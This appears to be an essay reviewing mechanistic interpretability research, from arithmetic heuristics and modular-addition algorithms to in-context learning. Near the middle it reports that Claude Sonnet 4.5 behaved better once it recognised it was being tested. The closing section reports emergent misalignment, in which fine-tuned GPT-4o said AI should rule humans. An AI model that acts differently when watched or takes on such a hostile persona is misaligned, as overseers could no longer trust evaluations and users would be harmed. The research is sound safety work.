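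Whether a given result reveals a mechanism depends on what counts as one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) observes that interpretability researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", although it also describes the belief that networks have one as the field's guiding idea. A result that fails a strict definition may still explain something. For example, a causal abstraction might not divide the network into parts in the way Stein requires.

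### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic should be a good place to look for a tidy mechanism, since people already know several procedures for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had two numbers and one of the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that each model treats as single tokens and problems that it answered correctly.

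They ran interchange interventions on single attention heads and MLP layers to find which ones mattered, swapping in activity from other problems, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how the probabilities of the answers to the original and substituted problems changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads carried information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. This circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when everything outside it was held at its average activity.

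About 200 neurons in each of those later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to compute the answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem, for instance when it is even, often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of answers directly.

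A simplified example shows how such rules can give an exact answer. Suppose a network is computing 226 − 68. One neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, is in all three groups.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, meaning a collection of narrow rules that each favour certain answers. They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic, then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and generally fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right because several rules apply to each problem. Switching off neurons from several of the rules relevant to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching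 off the same number from irrelevant rules.

This is very different from the column addition that children learn. It may help explain why other researchers had trouble finding a variable for the carried digit in Llama, since a bag of heuristics doesn't need one. But Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognise, so some of the order may come from the observers. They also warn that a model that processes 226 as three separate digits might work differently.

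A mechanist can fairly claim this as a success. Nikankin and colleagues themselves call the bag of heuristics the mechanism, and it has parts with roles whose contributions add up in a simple way. But no short procedure describes what the parts do together. Saying that the model does sums by adding the ones and carrying would be a neat functional explanation, but further detail couldn't complete it, because the model doesn't perform those steps.

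Krakauer and colleagues quote a broader statement about language models in general by researchers at Anthropic, who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in relatively simple contexts. The Anthropic researchers wrote that a faithful description apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", meaning a diagram with an arrow wherever one internal state affects another. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly roundabout way. But even a very large causal graph is a decomposition, and its size depends on what researchers choose as its nodes, so a better choice might make it smaller. The statement is stronger evidence that current descriptions are unmanageable than that every faithful description must be.

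Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the size of advanced models is unavoidable. Such a model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might have to fit into a paragraph. They reason that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. They add that a shorter account leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

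Their argument works well against a short explanation of everything a model does, but less well against an explanation of one behaviour, which is what researchers usually want. A library's catalogue system is easy to explain even though nobody could summarise all the books in a paragraph, and much of a language model's size may similarly go to storing facts. Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a tidy account of how a model usually behaves may not reveal which inputs make it behave differently.

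### Explaining from the top down

People who expect circuits to remain unmanageable can still look for higher-level explanations. Like defenders of effective theories, Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should begin with a complex system's large-scale properties. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks developed with Zou and others. Its basic units are patterns of activity across large populations of neurons, and it mostly leaves out how individual neurons connect.

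To find a model's representation of honesty, for example, Zou and colleagues design one task that requires honesty and a comparison task that doesn't. They record the model's internal activity on both and fit a linear model to it to get a direction in activation space. They can then monitor activity along this direction or push the activity along it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the approach, calls these two steps reading and control. Using such methods, Zou and colleagues raised a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, 18.1 percentage points above its unaided score.

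Representation engineering is useful, but it doesn't yet explain much. If changing activity along a direction changes how honestly a model answers, then that activity is a cause of the answer. This doesn't show how the model produces the activity or how later layers use it. Saying that a model lied because its honesty signal was low is close to saying, as in Molière, that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The explanation is better if the signal also predicts something else, such as which other questions the model will answer falsely. Representation engineering also requires access to the network's internals, so it doesn't support the view that researchers can explain behaviour without looking inside.

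Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction after spending much of 2024 trying to break models' activity into interpretable features. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's change from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on safety problems where it can test its progress on existing models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or steering the model along a direction, and adding complexity only when those fail.

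Its main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0% on existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. By comparing a single pair of prompts, researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They could explain why the model had behaved so well even though they understood very little of how it recognised a test.

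That explanation answers a contrastive question, why the rate was 0% rather than 8%, and according to Rumana's argument such answers can leave out most of the mechanism. But the explanation depends on the intervention having removed only the awareness, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to show that a change in behaviour isn't just a side effect of the steering.

Nanda and his colleagues list obstacles to finding mechanisms in large networks, but don't claim that the mechanisms are absent. The obstacles include superposition across layers, long sequences of actions with outside tools, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers interfere with one. They still regard complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and say they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with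 Nanda, goes further, calling Nanda's most ambitious vision for the field "probably dead". Even if researchers have good reasons to give up the search, that doesn't show that large networks have no tidy mechanism.

### Prediction without explanation

A bleaker conclusion is that researchers can predict what large networks do but not explain it at any level. Exact prediction requires no understanding, since anyone with a copy of a network can run it on an input and observe the output. On this view, coarse descriptions may reduce the computation needed for prediction, but they do not explain what the network does.

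The arithmetic study gives this conclusion some support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the smaller Llama model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few heuristics applied to them. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. To explain a particular mistake, one has to report that many small contributions added up to too little. Someone who knew these contributions could predict the mistake and still have little idea why the model failed on that problem and not on a similar one.

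Yet the same study does explain why the model is usually right but sometimes wrong. Column addition, carried out correctly, always gives the right answer, so a model that used it reliably wouldn't make these mistakes. A collection of overlapping rules can be right most of the time and still fail occasionally. An untidy mechanism can therefore explain a pattern of behaviour even when it explains little about a single output, so the bleak conclusion doesn't follow from untidiness alone.

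### Explanatory optimism

The principle of explanatory optimism contradicts this pessimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system like a neural network, given enough time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms.

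Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the principle is true, but they do argue that a network that succeeds on new inputs must have learned regularities from its training data, and that these regularities make a shorter description of the network possible. This gives some reason for hope, but a shorter description can still be too long. For example, a few thousand narrow rules might cover the roughly 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, but that is still far more rules than a person can keep in mind.

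They also quote a saying that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. This suggests that a network may have a tidy mechanism at one scale but not at a finer one. For example, the two-head circuit for repeated names is easy to understand, but it became more complicated as it was refined to be more accurate.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also avoid the problem by training tidier networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do it well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller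 than those in ordinary "dense" models that were equally good at predicting code.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The model does this in two steps.

1. At the opening mark, an early MLP layer produces two signals. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the signal for the presence of a mark as its key, which tells it where to attend. It copies the signal for the type of mark, and this raises the score of the matching one.

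The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its function is easy to describe, and each step in the description corresponds to parts that a person can inspect.

Another circuit shows how knowing the mechanism can help researchers predict errors that they would not expect from the description "the model counts brackets". The model has to close a list with one bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single open bracket gives among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. It also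 made the opposite mistake when the researchers put unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

Sparse models are easier to understand, but they need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose which circuits to study closely based on how simple the circuits seemed, and they acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

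*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time in sparse models, but not in dense ones. This is good evidence that a working language model can have readable parts, but it doesn't settle whether dense models have readable parts that don't correspond to individual weights. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes that researchers explicitly aim to make models interpretable by breaking them into parts, and that they prefer explanations with shorter total descriptions. Its method covers how to break a model into parts, but not how to describe the parts or check the result.

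Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with mappings that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long nested lists, which suggests that they may average over brackets too, though two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons.

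## Does it matter that one function can have several mechanisms?

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) illustrates multiple realisation with Guest and Martin's example of two clocks that look the same from the outside, though one is digital and the other analogue. Small neural networks provide less obvious examples, whose internal workings researchers can examine.

The best-studied of these networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

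### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too, so it had not just memorised its examples. They concluded that the network works in three steps, in which p is the prime modulus and w is 2πk/p for some whole number k between 1 and p − 1.

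1. The network turns a into the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. These are the coordinates of two points on a circle, at the angles wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the coordinates of the point at the angle w(a + b), using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
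3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so the angle w(a + b − c) is either zero or exactly k turns. Because p is prime, no other c gives a whole number of turns, so the right answer always gets the highest score.

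If p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4° apart. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 6 is at 308.6°, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97), which is at 102.9°, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.62.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's own score. The network solves this by adding up the scores from several values of k, called frequencies. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order round its circle, so a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another. Even two frequencies make a large difference to 3 + 6 modulo 7.

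| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. When the researchers removed any one of the five from the scores, the network did much worse, but when they removed everything except the five, its error fell by 70%. This is strong evidence about what the network computes, but weaker evidence about how attention and MLP layers, which mostly add and rescale, perform the multiplications in the second step.

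### Averaging points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock algorithm and found that some networks use a different one. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give every position the same weight, which prevents the attention layer from multiplying anything. Both kinds learned to answer perfectly.

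The networks with fixed attention also place the numbers on circles. But where the clock algorithm adds the two angles, these networks take the point halfway between a and b, which only requires addition. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm, because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket is a direction that depends only on a + b. The part in front depends only on a − b and determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. If a and b are equal, the midpoint is on the edge of the circle. If they are directly opposite each other, it is at the centre and has no direction. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the same as the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. A prime modulus above 2 is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite,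 but some come close.

The network still has to double the angle, because the direction gives only half the sum. Modulo 7, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 51.4° and the midpoint for 3 + 6 is at 231.4°, directly across the circle. Doubling either angle leads to 102.9°, the position of 2. A network can do this approximately with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t. The score for an answer c then comes to roughly

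|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows the results for four sums that all equal 2 modulo 7, using one frequency, k = 1.

| Sum | Clock: right answer, runner-up | Pizza: right answer, runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00, 0.62 | 1.00, 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.39 |
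| 3 + 6 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.22, 0.14 |

Both algorithms get all four sums right, so a test that records only the answers would give the same result for both. But a small disturbance that left the clock's answers unchanged could easily change the pizza's answer to 3 + 6.

Zhong and colleagues saw this difference when they reduced their networks to fewer circles. With a single circle, the pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The clock network's accuracy did not vary with a − b. With three circles, the pizza network got 91.4% right and the clock network 100%. The complete pizza network got every sum right because, at values of a − b where one circle was weak, others compensated.

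They also proposed two measures for telling the algorithms apart. *Distance irrelevance* is close to 0 if the score of the right answer depends entirely on a − b, and close to 1 if it hardly depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score changes when the point for a moves slightly with how it changes when the point for b does. In the pizza algorithm these changes are equal, since only the average of the two points matters. The pizza network scored 99% and the clock network 33%.

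Zhong and colleagues only partly explained one step of the pizza algorithm. They ran the MLP layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this did not show how. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues proposed that the neurons together carry out numerical integration, which approximates a continuous sum by adding many separate values.

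### A dispute about rearrangements

Modular addition is a simple example of a mathematical group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them and a way of undoing each one. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group. A network can learn to compute the result of doing two rearrangements in a row.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks combine rearrangements using matrices. If each rearrangement has a suitable matrix, multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. This generalises the clock algorithm, since a matrix can also represent turning through an angle. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then replicated the experiment exactly for five and six objects, but *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) concluded instead that the networks sort rearrangements into families called cosets. One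 family contains the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move the first object to third place. If one rearrangement does that, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination moves the first object to fifth. Enough facts of this kind identify a single rearrangement.

Both groups were studying the same kind of network, although their explanations look like two mechanisms for one function. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both groups had missed. For five objects, a network can learn five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each rearrangement of the objects swaps these vectors among themselves. The network therefore uses matrices, as Chughtai's group had claimed. Each matrix also determines which vector goes where, so it contains the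 information about families that Stander's group had noticed.

Wu and colleagues tested their account by turning it into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the calculation faster. Their program was three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the remaining networks, their account may be wrong, or it may leave too much unexplained to support a good guarantee.

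Different explanations of a network don't always describe different mechanisms. In this case, Chughtai's and Stander's groups each seem to have described part of one mechanism. This differs from the problem of several algorithms fitting one network equally well, because here a closer look at the weights showed how the two accounts combine.

### The claim of a shared algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are also versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and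 only 10 is on both lists.

A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, so the exact theorem doesn't help, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. With modulus 59 and k = 15, for instance, neurons that respond strongly to one number also respond strongly to the numbers four above and four below it, which are its neighbours on the circle for that frequency. In the example of 3 + 6 modulo 7, the runners-up to the right answer, 2, are 1 and 3 at k = 1 and 5 and 6 at k = 2, so only 2 scores well at both frequencies.

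McCracken and colleagues trained transformers of both kinds, as well as simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. When they replaced neurons in the first layer with plain waves, one depending on a and one on b, the networks usually remained fully accurate. They also proved that, if the frequencies are random, the number a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus adds a roughly fixed number of frequencies. Their experiments agreed. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn every available frequency, as earlier researchers had already found.

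Other researchers have found parts of the same pattern in different settings. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that studies of modular addition consistently find the numbers arranged in a circle. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, in a network trained on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15, each neuron's preferred position in the output is the sum of its preferred positions in the two inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the products from the trigonometric identities in a model that generates an image of the answer.

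McCracken and colleagues don't deny that clock and pizza circuits differ. They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections. Programmers can implement that method with different data structures. However, a more abstract description rules out less. They acknowledge that their main theorem about neurons is simple to prove because any wave-like neuron satisfies it. Their algorithm excludes column addition and a memorised table of answers, but it doesn't distinguish between ways of combining waves.

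*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same group, makes the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer are nearly the same even in detail. The researchers downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the values entering the neurons of one frequency in each. In both networks these values formed a filled disc, as they should if the network averages points. The researchers then compared hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock algorithm in its strict form "does not occur naturally in practice".

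Their measurements don't all support this. The two kinds of transformer hardly differ in which pairs of numbers make their neurons respond most. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rate the difference on Zhong and colleagues' gradient measure as very strong, though some individual networks overlap. They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond to a combination of a and b that simple averaging doesn't produce, and suggest that attention multiplies a little. Zhong and colleagues' two networks could receive similar discs as input and still score differently, because later processing can reduce the dependence on a − b.

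Some networks avoid the pizza's weakness. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks that receive a and b side by side instead of added together, the neurons kept the coordinates of the two points separate and responded about equally to all pairs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976 in every network it tested on addition modulo 31, which is far from the pizza pattern. It also shows that a good fit can be misleading, since a formula based on one algorithm accounted for 81% of the variation in artificial data made with the other.

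Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the networks with separate coordinates as part of the same family, because adding the two points turns their representation into the pizza's disc. This is mathematically correct, but adding the points is also the step that brings pairs of nearly opposite numbers close to the centre, so a description that ignores it leaves out why 3 + 6 is hard for a pizza network.

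### Which questions each account answers

Someone who thinks functional explanations can be complete will say that the shared algorithm is the explanation, because it shows why networks with different designs and different random starting points all learn a handful of circles, and why the number of circles grows only logarithmically with the modulus. One could not guess this growth from knowing that a network can add, so it counts against Shapiro's suspicion that laws covering very different mechanisms would be dull. The pattern is the same whether a network multiplies coordinates or averages points, and it would be hard to see in a list of each network's weights.

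A mechanist will point out that "it puts the numbers on circles and combines them" was true of both of Zhong and colleagues' networks, so it couldn't distinguish them. The networks differ in how strongly they favour the right answer and in how they respond to damage. An engineer who wants to shrink a network by removing circles needs to know which kind it is, since a pizza network with one circle fails on most sums. McCracken and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind, deleting neurons from a network without attention. It had two groups of four neurons that could be removed entirely with little effect on its accuracy. No one could have identified those groups from the abstract algorithm alone.

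The mechanist's examples are convincing, but they don't show that only a description of parts would have helped. "Average the two points and double the angle" is itself a functional description. It names no attention heads or neurons, and it predicts the failures on nearly opposite numbers. The vaguer description was inadequate because it lacked detail. Some of the evidence for the more specific one didn't require looking inside the networks. Distance irrelevance depends only on the scores they give to right answers, so a researcher who could see those scores, and not just the answers, could have noticed the pizza algorithm's weakness.

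However, a network that adds angles and one that keeps the two points separate until later can both have scores that hardly depend on a − b, so researchers had to examine the neurons to tell them apart. Someone who wants a guarantee that a network is accurate, without trying every input, may also need more detail than any short list of steps provides, as Wu and colleagues found with rearrangements.

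How much detail someone who only uses a network needs depends on which mistakes matter to them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to answer questions about repeating quantities, such as the time four hours after 18:00. Its neurons track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal numbers better than a 24-hour day. This is another way of doing modular addition with circles. A model that instead put the hours on a single circle of 24 would need no extra step to pass midnight, whereas one that first works out 18 + 8 = 26 still has to turn 26 into 2. Someone who uses the model to plan night shifts would want to know which method it uses, and could start by testing it on times that run past midnight.

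## What changed when functional accounts were checked against circuits

In the modular addition networks, researchers worked out the steps and found the parts that carry them out at about the same time. With a large language model, someone usually has a functional account long before anyone can trace a circuit. The account may come from the model's own description of its method, a piece of mathematics, a pattern in the model's behaviour, or a theory about human minds. Researchers have now checked accounts from each of these sources against models' internals, and some have held up better than others.

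### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

This is a good functional account, and it could be false. If it is right, removing the carried 1 inside the network should change the answer from 95 to 85, as in the similar test on Llama.

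To see what the model had done, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, using features, patterns of activity that each respond to a recognisable kind of input. They drew a graph of which features strengthened which others during the sum. The graph showed two parallel paths and no carrying. One path used approximate values of the two numbers and estimated the total at about 92. The second responded to the numbers' final digits, 6 and 9, and raised the scores of answers ending in 5. Together, the paths favoured 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

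The model's explanation was therefore wrong about the carrying, but right that the last digit comes from the 6 and the 9. A model learns to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but it learns to calculate sums internally because training rewards right answers, so its explanations need not match its calculations. The account that replaced the model's own is also functional, since it describes the steps as "estimate the size, work out the last digit, combine them" without identifying the parts of the network involved. It resembles the narrow rules that other researchers found in Llama.

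Behaviour alone could have cast doubt on the claim that the model carries. On 36 + 59, someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, and makes this mistake only on sums that need a carry. A model that combines a rough size with an exact last digit should sometimes be ten too high as well, because its estimate can miss in either direction. A column adder would be unlikely to answer 105. Williams and colleagues urge researchers to study such patterns of breakdown as signatures of particular algorithms. The test only works on sums that the model sometimes gets wrong, so it would need harder ones than 36 + 59.

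The circuit evidence has limits. The graph describes the substitute model, which only approximates the real one, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding also applies only to sums that the model does without writing out the steps. When the model writes out a long addition digit by digit, each carried 1 appears in the text, where later steps can use it, so the textbook account may be correct in that case.

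### Learning from examples in a prompt

If a prompt contains "sea → mer", "dog → chien" and then "cheese →", a language model will usually continue with "fromage". It has picked up the task from two examples without any change to its parameters. One proposal is that the model does gradient descent in a single pass, as training does over many. Gradient descent measures the error on some examples and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it.

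Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention is capable of this. Suppose the task is to predict y from x with a rule of the form y = w · x, and the learner starts with w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

w = η · Σ_i y_i x_i, so the prediction for a new x is η · Σ_i y_i (x_i · x).

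An attention head without the softmax computes the same sum as the gradient step if its query is the new x, its keys are the x values of the examples, and its values are their y values multiplied by the step size η. For example, if the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the sum of y times x is 2 + 8 = 10. A step size of 0.2 gives w = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks of this type on many such problems, and the trained networks made nearly the same predictions as the gradient step.

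*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to pretrained language models. It reported that putting examples in the prompt changed a model's internal activity in some of the same ways as fine-tuning (further training) on those examples. This extension has not held up well. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with random weights got comparable similarity scores, although such networks can't learn anything from a prompt.

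The formula also has two consequences that anyone can test without looking inside the model. First, the order of the examples shouldn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order. *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) found that order affected a pretrained LLaMA model and gradient descent differently. Second, wrong labels should matter a great deal, because gradient descent would fit them. But *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that random labels barely hurt performance on many classification tasks. Later work found that larger models do follow deliberately reversed labels, so that result doesn't hold at every model size.

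A more complicated kind of gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time might account for the effects of order, but it lacks the simple formula that made the original proposal easy to test.

Evidence from inside pretrained models suggests that they form a compact record of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the outputs of a small number of attention heads over prompts that gave examples of, say, antonyms. When they added the resulting vector to a prompt without examples, the model often produced an antonym. Gradient descent could still be the process that produces the vector, but this result gives no particular reason to think so.

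In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on artificial tasks and asked which strategy a rational learner would adopt, without looking inside the networks. One task involves drawing balls from urns. Suppose the balls are red or blue, and every training sequence comes from one of two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%. A memorising strategy uses the draws to work out how likely each of these two urns is. A generalising strategy allows for any mixture and estimates it from the draws. After three red balls and one blue, the memorising strategy gives the next ball about an 84% chance of being red, compared with about 67% for the generalising strategy. The network's prediction shows which strategy it is closer to.

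Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies. In simplified form, the weights follow from

log-odds of memorising = n · ΔL − ΔK,

where n is the effective amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memoriser predicts the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. If ΔL is 0.01 and ΔK is 50, the strategies are level when n reaches 5,000. With twice as many urns, there is more to memorise, and knowing them gives less of an advantage. If ΔK doubles to 100 and ΔL halves to 0.005, the strategies are level only at 20,000. The time before the network turns to memorising should therefore grow faster than the number of urns, and the experiments showed this faster-than-proportional growth. The account predicted the outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to the weights.

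It is hard to call this account empty or unconfirmed. It explains why the network changes strategy, which a diagram of the final circuit might not. A mechanist can rightly object that it leaves out which heads store the urns and what removing them would do. It also covers small networks trained on artificial data, not pretrained language models.

### A bad character

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers on those questions.

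One explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant was speaking in the training examples. An assistant that secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant will behave badly on other topics too. Betley and colleagues did not fully explain the result, but one of their controls supports this explanation. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code produced no general misbehaviour. If the code itself had been the cause, the two versions should have had similar effects.

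"It adopted a bad persona" could easily be a placeholder, since it may mean only that the model behaves badly in many ways. Its value as an explanation depends on what else it predicts. It suggests that training on other signs of bad character should cause broad misbehaviour as effectively as training on bad code, and that the various kinds of misbehaviour should have a common cause inside the network.

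Both predictions did well. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health. They then compared models before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that stood out was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. It also helped to predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found that a direction taken from one misaligned model could suppress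 misbehaviour in others trained on different data.

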